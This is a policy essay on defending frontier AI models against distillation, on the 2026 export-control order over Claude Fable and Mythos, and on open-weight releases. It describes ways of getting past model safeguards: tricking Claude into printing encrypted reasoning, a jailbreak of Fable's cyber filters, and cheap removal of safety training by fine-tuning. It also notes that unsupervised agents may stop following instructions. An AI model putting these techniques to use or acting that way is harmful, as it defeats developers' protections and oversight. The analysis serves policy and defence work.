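Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, which has created a market for resellers known as transfer stations. They obtain accounts elsewhere, often fraudulently, and pass on requests from customers in China. Most of the demand would exist without distillation, because many Chinese programmers and researchers want to use a blocked model in their daily work. Their requests can hide distillation, as in one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the two kinds of traffic. CNAS found a reseller that lists banned accounts as a normal business expense.

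Legal businesses can hide a distiller too. Routing services, which let a software company reach many developers' models through a single connection, may send requests under their own name. A distiller can also run free routing software on its own computers, and then no outside company knows how it has divided its requests.

| Company | What it can see | Why that may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Developer selling through its own API | Prompts, account details, network addresses, behaviour over time | It cannot see who is behind a reseller or what the customer asks elsewhere |
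| Cloud company hosting the model | The same four things for the requests it handles | Its privacy promises restrict what it can examine or pass on |
| Routing service | Which customer sent a request, and how the customer spreads requests across models | It has no duty to tell the developer and earns money from volume |
| Reseller | Often everything, if it forwards the requests itself | Hiding the customer is its business |

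Resellers can disguise everything except the prompt, since the model has to read it, but a single prompt rarely proves distillation. Anthropic gives the example of a request for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, which any customer might send. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it.

### Identity checks and filters

Identity checks make fraudulent accounts more expensive. Anthropic has tightened them for students, start-ups and security researchers because distillers had exploited the special programmes for these groups most. But a reseller can replace a banned account within hours, so developers now try to remove whole networks of accounts. According to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, OpenAI has banned thousands of linked accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others.

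Developers also use filters to detect attempts to extract reasoning. The Chinese financial journalist 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic's filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. That rate is low, but distillation attempts are also rare. If one request in a thousand were an attempt and the filter caught 95 per cent of them, then out of a million requests it would block 950 attempts and up to 999 legitimate requests. Up to about half of the blocks would therefore affect innocent customers. The average customer would hardly notice, but a developer that banned accounts after a single blocked request would ban many innocent customers.

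### Hiding the reasoning

The most promising technical defence is to withhold a model's reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. OpenAI found a similar advantage for full reasoning in cybersecurity. Summaries are clearly less useful for distillation, but a student trained on them can still become good at programming.

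Some customers got Claude to reveal its reasoning even though the reasoning was encrypted. A customer has to send the encrypted block back with each new message so that Claude can continue its work, and these customers got Claude to print the block's contents by changing the earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error if the earlier conversation has been changed. On several models this check applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, but on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to everyone. On the newest models, only the account that created a block of reasoning, or a linked account, can use it.

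Anthropic has also set stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying and, since 24 September, has charged for requests that its most accurate filters block. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that these measures have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent.

If the number of tokens MiniMax is estimated to have extracted fell by 90 per cent, 12 to 31 billion would remain, or about two to five times R1's fine-tuning data. A 99 per cent cut would leave at most half as much data as R1's fine-tuning used. Anthropic's measurement of the reduction is also incomplete. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as counting reasoning tokens, which leaves out ordinary answers, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it knows about.

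OpenAI reports an even larger improvement. In its internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). If those rates applied to each attempt, a distiller would need an average of 500 attempts per trace instead of about two.

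The lower success rate makes traces more expensive to collect if the developer charges for failed attempts. Suppose a distiller wants 800,000 traces, about the number of examples in R1's fine-tuning set, and each attempt costs 12 cents (8,000 tokens at $15 per million). The set would cost about $178,000 at the old success rate and $48 million at the new one. A company of Alibaba's size could still afford it, but would probably get better value from summaries or a less protected model. It might also find a new trick that the tests did not cover.

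Hiding a teacher model's reasoning does not protect against a distiller who uses the teacher to clean data or grade a student model's attempts, because those uses need only a verdict. Limiting request volume and detecting repetitive requests are more useful there.

### Altering the answers

The September advisory also recommends giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) shows that altering a model's written reasoning can make it less useful as training material while keeping the model's accuracy the same. In tests on mathematics problems, student models trained on the altered text did significantly worse than those trained on normal text from an equally accurate teacher model.

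A distiller who expects this defence can adapt the student's training and recover much of the lost ability. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Chinese companies already check the answers they collect for such countermeasures. The worse problem is that a developer may mistake an ordinary customer for a distiller. Unlike a customer whose request is blocked, that customer may not notice and may put a subtly worse answer into a product. Developers should restrict this method to changes that leave the answer correct, even though these hinder the distiller less.

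### Sharing signals

A distillation campaign spread over three developers and two cloud companies may look small to each of them. Anthropic already sends technical indicators to other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. CNAS wants the industry to do this routinely, with a shared database of digital fingerprints of suspicious prompts. Companies could then identify a common campaign by matching fingerprints, without disclosing the prompts. The fingerprints would have to match similar prompts as well as identical ones, or a distiller could avoid detection by changing a word.

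American law makes companies cautious about sharing information. Competitors may worry about antitrust law, and the Stored Communications Act limits what a provider can disclose about its customers. CNAS proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission confirm that companies may share signals that do not reveal content. This would require few resources and no change in the law, so it seems a sensible first step. But it would not give cloud or routing companies much reason to take part, because they earn money from the traffic and do not depend on any one model staying ahead.

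### The Entity List and sanctions

Technical defences make distillation harder, but a company that is caught loses little more than its accounts. Just Security therefore proposes that the government impose penalties in stages. It would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, then sanction the individuals and resellers involved, and cut the developers off from the US financial system only if they did not stop.

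The Commerce Department put Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Z.AI had nevertheless extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The listing restricts sales of chips and other controlled goods, but CNAS noted in June that the department did not count a model's answers, delivered through an API, as a controlled item. A listing can make distilled data harder to use by restricting a company's compute, but the Zhipu case suggests that it does little to stop the company from collecting the data.

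Sanctions could reach further because they can forbid American companies to provide any services to the firms they target. Their effect would vary by firm. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, has more to lose than a start-up that sells mainly in China, and resellers can reopen under new names. Sanctions would also hurt foreign businesses that have built Chinese models into their products, and China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States cannot easily replace.

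The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously on 22 April 2026, would make some of this routine. The State Department would regularly assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of the companies behind them. The committee of agencies that controls the Entity List would have to formally decide whether to add each company, and the president could impose sanctions. The public list may be the most useful part, provided the government publishes enough evidence for others to catch mistakes like those in the September advisory.

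### What the defences cost other people

Preserved thinking can break software that edits earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation. Developers can have the API discard the reasoning instead, but Anthropic warns that the model may then use significantly more tokens, which the customer pays for. Some legitimate customers also pay for requests that the filters block by mistake.

O'Shei, a software developer, makes a more serious complaint. Companies increasingly let AI agents work for long periods without supervision, and the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions often appears in its reasoning. A customer who cannot read the reasoning may not notice until the agent has deleted something. Summaries help, but the customer has to trust the model's developer to include the warning signs. Developers could offer the full reasoning to customers whose identity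 they have verified, though this would favour large companies over individuals.

To test a model, safety researchers may send it thousands of similar prompts about one skill and ask it to explain its answers, which looks very much like distillation. Special access for researchers would help, but distillers have already abused such programmes, so developers would have to check applicants carefully.

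Better detection also means more surveillance. Anthropic could trace accounts to named people because developers keep detailed records of who uses their models and how. But Amazon's cloud service promises customers that it will not share their prompts or the model's answers with the model's developer, and many businesses choose it for that reason. Weakening that promise to catch a few distillers would reduce every customer's privacy. The regional ban also puts privacy at risk, since ordinary Chinese users who turn to resellers may let strangers read everything they type.

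Developers also lose revenue when they block distillers. 许 reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. That is several times Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns, so those campaigns were probably a small part of all distillation traffic. A developer under pressure to show growth has a reason to let distillers continue, and distillers can move to whichever company allows them.

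### Theft, breach of contract or standard practice

US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique in AI development. They said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted by AsiaOne.

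Critics are right that distillation is a common technique, which American companies use every day. Distillers also pay for many of the answers they collect. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using those answers to build competing models, but violating such terms is ordinarily a breach of contract rather than a crime. Critics add that American developers trained their own models on other people's writing without asking.

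The American legal case is stronger when it rests on how the companies got access. CNAS argues that using false credentials may be wire fraud and may also break the federal law against computer hacking. Trade-secret law is less certain to apply. It allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, but it prohibits getting the secret through misrepresentation. IAPS thinks that a model's capabilities together might count as a trade secret, but admits this would be a new interpretation. Hidden reasoning seems a better candidate than ordinary answers, because the developer tries to keep it secret and does not sell it.

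Anthropic has itself been sued over how it obtained training data. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that it could lawfully train models on books it had bought, but that it had no legal excuse for downloading millions of pirated copies. It later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. By the same reasoning, a Chinese company that opened thousands of accounts under false names to get a model's answers has done something worse than one that bought answers openly and broke the seller's terms, even if both used the answers to train equally good models.

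## Export controls on models and on access to them

Only a government can make it a crime to serve the suspicious accounts that a developer can close voluntarily. US export controls on AI began with chips in October 2022. In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended them to model weights, and in June 2026 it used them to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. The last step was by far the largest, because a developer can sell a model worldwide without sending its weights abroad, but not without giving customers access.

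### The 2025 rule on weights

In the last full week of the Biden administration, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued a rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created a licence category, numbered 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That much computing would take 50,000 H100 chips about two months at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

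The rule had important exceptions. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could move weights without a licence except to places under a US arms embargo, such as China. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The rule's reach therefore depended on what other developers published. This was sensible, since a licence cannot protect a capability that anyone can download.

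The rule also covered some weights trained abroad, if the chips used to train them relied on American technology. It could have kept developers from placing copies of their best models in poorly guarded foreign data centres. It would have done little to prevent theft, which bypasses licensing, or distillation, which doesn't require the weights.

The Trump administration announced the end of the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and hurt relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule and left the formal repeal for later. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), the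 weights category was still unenforced in June 2026.

### Why using a model was not an export

When a customer in Paris sends a question to a model in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only text crosses the border. BIS (2009) considered a similar case in an advisory opinion on rented computing capacity. It decided that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology, so the service is not subject to the export rules and the provider need not ask about a customer's nationality. BIS kept an exception for providers who know that their service will directly help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons.

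In a later opinion, BIS decided that cloud companies need no deemed export licence for foreign staff who maintain their systems, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) says that a foreigner who uses software on an American server has not received an export of software, but adds that "there may be export of technology". An AI model's answer might therefore count as an export if it explained unpublished details of how to make a controlled product. That would cover particular answers, not every use of the model.

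Members of Congress have also assumed that the law has a gap on remote access. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). Senator McCormick's office (2025), introducing the Senate version, said that the 2018 export control law does not explicitly cover such access. Legislators sometimes spell out powers an agency already has, so this doesn't prove that BIS lacks the power. But BIS had also told companies for 17 years that remote use was not an export.

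BIS has since worked around this problem for chips. Its November 2026 rule requires licences for chips going into data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). This control applies to the hardware, so the same approach cannot cover a model running on American servers, because no hardware leaves the country.

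### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable was for the public and had filters that blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos had fewer filters and went to a small group of trusted partners who used it to defend their systems.

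Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's filters. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The White House consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), which believed that someone could strip away Fable's guardrails (*Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*, 2026).

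Officials say they spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence, effective immediately, to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable's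 users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos without a licence to organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained unavailable. On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

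The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had also promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity.

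### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The reason Lutnick gave in his letter was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, as Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In public, the White House adviser David Sacks instead stressed the jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly when Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). Another official called export controls "a last resort", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*.

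Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the examples it had seen were minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if everyone had to withdraw models for this reason, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

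Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It acknowledged that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. But all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave a Chinese intelligence service nothing it could not get from a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. The tests also covered only the reported technique, while the NSA was reportedly concerned about Fable's guardrails in general. In the letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and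 whether other public models had the same capability. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without those evaluations.

### Whether the order was lawful

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers Lutnick relied on. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used it before. It also comes with a process of public notice and consultation between agencies, and the House members asked whether Lutnick had followed it.

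The second power lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a licence because a foreign military intelligence service might get the item. Mayer Brown thinks Fable's hacking ability gave BIS some factual basis for that worry. But the power is limited to particular countries, and Lutnick applied it to all foreigners.

Both powers also depend on treating access to a model as an export, which contradicts BIS's own opinions. An agency can change its position, but it would normally be expected to explain why. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Because the government lifted the controls so soon afterwards, the court may never rule on the main question.

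### What the order could have stopped

The order would have had no effect on someone who stole the weights, but it could have affected distillation and direct misuse by foreign states. Anthropic already banned use from China, so the people the government worried about were already getting access through false identities and resellers. To pass a nationality check, they would have had to forge one more document.

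The shutdown itself kept these users out, along with everyone else. But it came three days after the launch, by which time distillers could have started on Fable. It could deny anyone at most 18 days of use, which is short compared with China's lag of several months.

A nationality rule is also poorly suited to stopping the jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a British hospital's security team lost access. The administration probably chose export law because it was the quickest legal tool available, and the order worked better as leverage than as a barrier. In less than three weeks, the government had obtained a stronger filter and promises of earlier access to future models. By September Lutnick was satisfied, and told Axios that "they've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

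### What it cost

The damage was modest for most customers because Anthropic's older models stayed online and few companies can have depended on Fable, which was three days old. Companies whose software switched automatically to the newest model had more trouble. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that a foreign employee might reach a controlled model indirectly, through a sales or coding tool that passed requests to it. To prevent this, a company would have to trace all such connections and know the nationality of everyone who used them.

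Foreign employees at Anthropic could not use the company's best models for two weeks. The new filter causes a longer-lasting problem by blocking more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The order also partly undermined its own security purpose, because it took Mythos away from defenders but did not affect attackers who used other models. More than 80 security executives and experts called the ban "dangerous" and asked the government to reverse it, according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026).

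Allies fared worst. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. The organisations approved on 26 June were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos to its international partners. Lutnick's first letter made no distinction between allies and China, although the 2025 rule, which the administration had attacked for insulting friendly countries, had made one.

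### GPS, Galileo and the fear of being cut off

Satellite navigation is an example of how allies respond to relying on access that another country can withdraw. The US military built GPS and, until May 2000, deliberately degraded the civilian signal, which could cause errors of up to 100 metres. Even after that, the United States could still deny GPS to a whole region. The European Commission proposed a European system, Galileo, in 1999, and European governments approved it in 2002 despite American objections. Galileo began offering services in December 2016, by which time it had cost roughly €10 billion.

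Fear of losing GPS was only part of the reason, since Europe also wanted jobs, a stronger space industry and better accuracy. But the timing suggests that the fear mattered. Once Europeans had started to worry about dependence, a better signal did not reassure them, because Washington could take it away again.

Britain later faced the same problem with Galileo, when the EU shut it out of work on the system's encrypted government service after Brexit. In 2018 Britain set aside £92 million to plan its own system, which might have cost up to £5 billion. Britain still had GPS, and it dropped the plan two years later. Allies seem to duplicate a technology when they can afford to and have no substitute they trust.

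Few countries can afford to build their own frontier AI. Galileo took 17 years from proposal to first services, which was tolerable because satellite navigation was still just as useful by then. A frontier model that took 17 years to build would be obsolete by the time it was finished. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that could match the frontier for €1 billion today would need between €8 billion and €43 billion in three years.

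Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies hedge by negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers, pooling resources with neighbours and keeping open-weight models in reserve. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and a company can switch to one in weeks. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office and signed by five senators, warned of a switch to Chinese models. The senators noted that shares in one Chinese AI lab, already on the Entity List, roughly doubled after the June shutdown. The rise shows that investors expected customers to switch, not that customers did, but the expectation was reasonable.

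### Narrower designs

| Design | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for every foreigner | Order of 12 June | The government need not know who is dangerous | Treats allies as adversaries and requires nationality checks |
| Named prohibited users | Most earlier BIS letters | Hardly affects anyone else | Resellers and front companies |
| Approved customers | Mythos 5 from 26 June | Someone can vet each customer | Shuts out useful customers who are not on the list |
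| Staged release | GPT-5.6 | Defenders get a head start | Only a delay |

The private letters that BIS sends to companies usually concern particular buyers, such as a Chinese chip factory, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Targeting buyers works fairly well for machines, which must be delivered to an address, but it would work less well for a model, which banned customers can still reach through resellers. Like sanctions on distillers, a list of prohibited users would mostly deter large companies that have American business to lose.

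Approved lists are more secure, provided they are short. A developer can vet a few hundred organisations but not the hundreds of millions of people who use a popular chatbot. The letter of 26 June also solved the nationality problem by covering the foreign employees of approved organisations, which can tell much more easily than Anthropic who works for them. Its worst fault was that the first list left out allied security agencies and companies, which the government could easily have included.

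A list gives officials a lot of power over who may use the best tools, and Lutnick published no criteria for joining it. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling the company out. Whether or not they were right, companies have a reason to avoid criticising officials who can cut off their customers with a letter.

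Staged release limits that power by giving the list an end date. It especially suits cybersecurity, because defenders can use the time to repair flaws before attackers get the same model. The benefit depends on how many flaws they repair. If a model can find 1,000 serious flaws and defenders fix 50 a week, an eight-week head start still leaves 600 unrepaired. Staged release would do less against biological weapons, because defenders can't remove people's vulnerability to them in eight weeks.

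Any of these designs would work better with published rules. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use an existing holding category for new technologies to set technical thresholds for every developer. Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability. The government should check such scores itself, because a developer has an incentive to score its own failures leniently.

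The senators also want companies to get notice, a chance to present technical evidence, deadlines for decisions and a way to appeal. An emergency order could still come first, with the hearing a few days later. For the few models that are much better at hacking than anything already public, a staged release that starts with approved defenders in both the United States and allied countries is probably best. The limits on access should end on a fixed date, or sooner if an equally capable open-weight model appears.

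## Open release of model weights

Restrictions on a closed model lose most of their value once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Because the owner releases the weights deliberately, measures against theft and smuggling don't apply. Developers and governments can only influence whether the weights are released, when, and in what form.

### What the publisher hands over

A release consists mainly of the weight files and the code needed to run them. When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026, it also included a 47-page technical report and its software for serving the model, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Anyone with the files can run the model privately, train it further or remove its refusals.

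Anyone who downloads the weights can also distil the model without the account bans, request limits and hidden reasoning that protect a closed model. They can train on the full set of probabilities behind each word instead of the text alone. American companies learn from Chinese models this way too. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, note that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its Nemotron series.

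Publishers usually withhold the training data and much of the method, so recipients can improve the model but can't rebuild it from scratch. Moonshot, for example, gave no details of the data or compute behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, the improved version it announced in October (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Some companies release more. Nvidia publishes most of its training data, and in October DeepSeek published the internal software it uses to run its models cheaply, engineering knowledge that the leading companies normally guard.

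### Why control ends at release

A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, as the UK AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The company can release a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it.

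The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which is cheap to undo. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200. Closed models share this weakness if customers can train them further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment that broke an OpenAI model's safeguards through OpenAI's own service, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. OpenAI can detect such an attempt, close the account and repair the service, but Moonshot can do nothing about a copy of Kimi K3 on somebody else's computer.

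### US encryption controls in the 1990s

The US government tried to stop the spread of strong encryption software in the 1990s because encryption could hide foreign messages from American intelligence. The law treated such software as a munition, and for much of the decade companies could easily export only products with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days, mostly using spare time on about 120 workstations.

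Individuals quickly got around the export controls on encryption. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for strongly encrypting email, and others soon copied it abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The controls did not cover books, so MIT Press printed PGP's source code in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version and legally rebuilt the program. The State Department had earlier let Phil Karn, an engineer, export a textbook containing encryption code but classified a disk with the same code as a munition.

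Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued in 1995. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained speech, but the court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. That April, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger.

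Foreign competition probably mattered as much as the lawsuits. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Under the new rules, American companies could sell strong encryption to most of the world after a single review, and programmers could post open-source code online if they notified the government.

The controls did slow the spread of strong encryption to ordinary people abroad by several years. Netscape had sales and staff to protect, so it obeyed the law and gave most foreign users a weaker browser than Americans had, though determined users had had PGP since 1991. The controls also left weak spots in American software. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, which attackers could exploit to read private traffic. If a ban on publishing weights worked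 the same way, it would mostly affect law-abiding businesses and do much less to stop the people the government worries about.

### Where the comparison fails

A home computer could run the encryption program PGP, but some open models need far more hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, and at one byte per parameter it needs the memory of at least 35 H100 chips. Few individuals own that much hardware, but they can use a company that hosts open models. UK AISI estimates from advertised prices that a long simulated cyberattack costs $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Expensive hardware therefore limits how many attacks someone can run at once more than it limits whether they can run one at all.

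The cost of training is a more important difference between frontier models and encryption software. A skilled programmer anywhere could write an encryption program from published papers, but only a few companies can afford to train a model near the frontier. To prevent a release, a government that acted before publication would have to regulate or persuade far fewer people than in the 1990s.

The free-speech argument is also weaker for weights than for source code. In the encryption cases, Bernstein and Junger could argue that programmers read source code to exchange ideas. Printing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take nearly two billion pages, and nobody could learn much by reading them. A court might still protect weights as speech, but the encryption cases don't settle the question.

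### Who publishes the strongest models

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. On 20 October, Xiaomi's latest model led the open models in the index compiled by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Three days later, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. The main American publishers of open-weight models include Nvidia, Amazon and Reflection, a start-up whose Beam is the strongest American model under a permissive licence.

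*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3 because it ran out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model on their own chips, so a shortage of chips may encourage open release.

Open models trail closed ones by roughly three to seven months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability in the first months of 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

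Open-weight models may be further behind in hacking ability. UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

These figures depend heavily on which tests are used. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks for every period, since each set suits the models of its own time. An old test can make the gap look small because both open and closed models score near full marks. All the figures also leave out unreleased closed models.

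### The UK-US assessment of Kimi K3

The British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned release of Kimi K3's weights. In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The other test is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Most of the figures below come from this assessment, but the ExploitBench average for American models comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

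| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 on average | 28.5 of 32 on average |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two best |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

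The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attack, so a real network would usually be harder to attack. The testers called the assessment preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. One complete attack in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. But an attacker with a private copy can keep trying. If the true rate were 10 per cent, ten attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success.

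The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The table therefore overstates the gap for a criminal, who can get Kimi K3 without effective safeguards but would have to bypass a closed model's filters.

### Removing hacking skills before release

Moonshot took more care with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing security-related material from two stages of training while keeping the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0 per cent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

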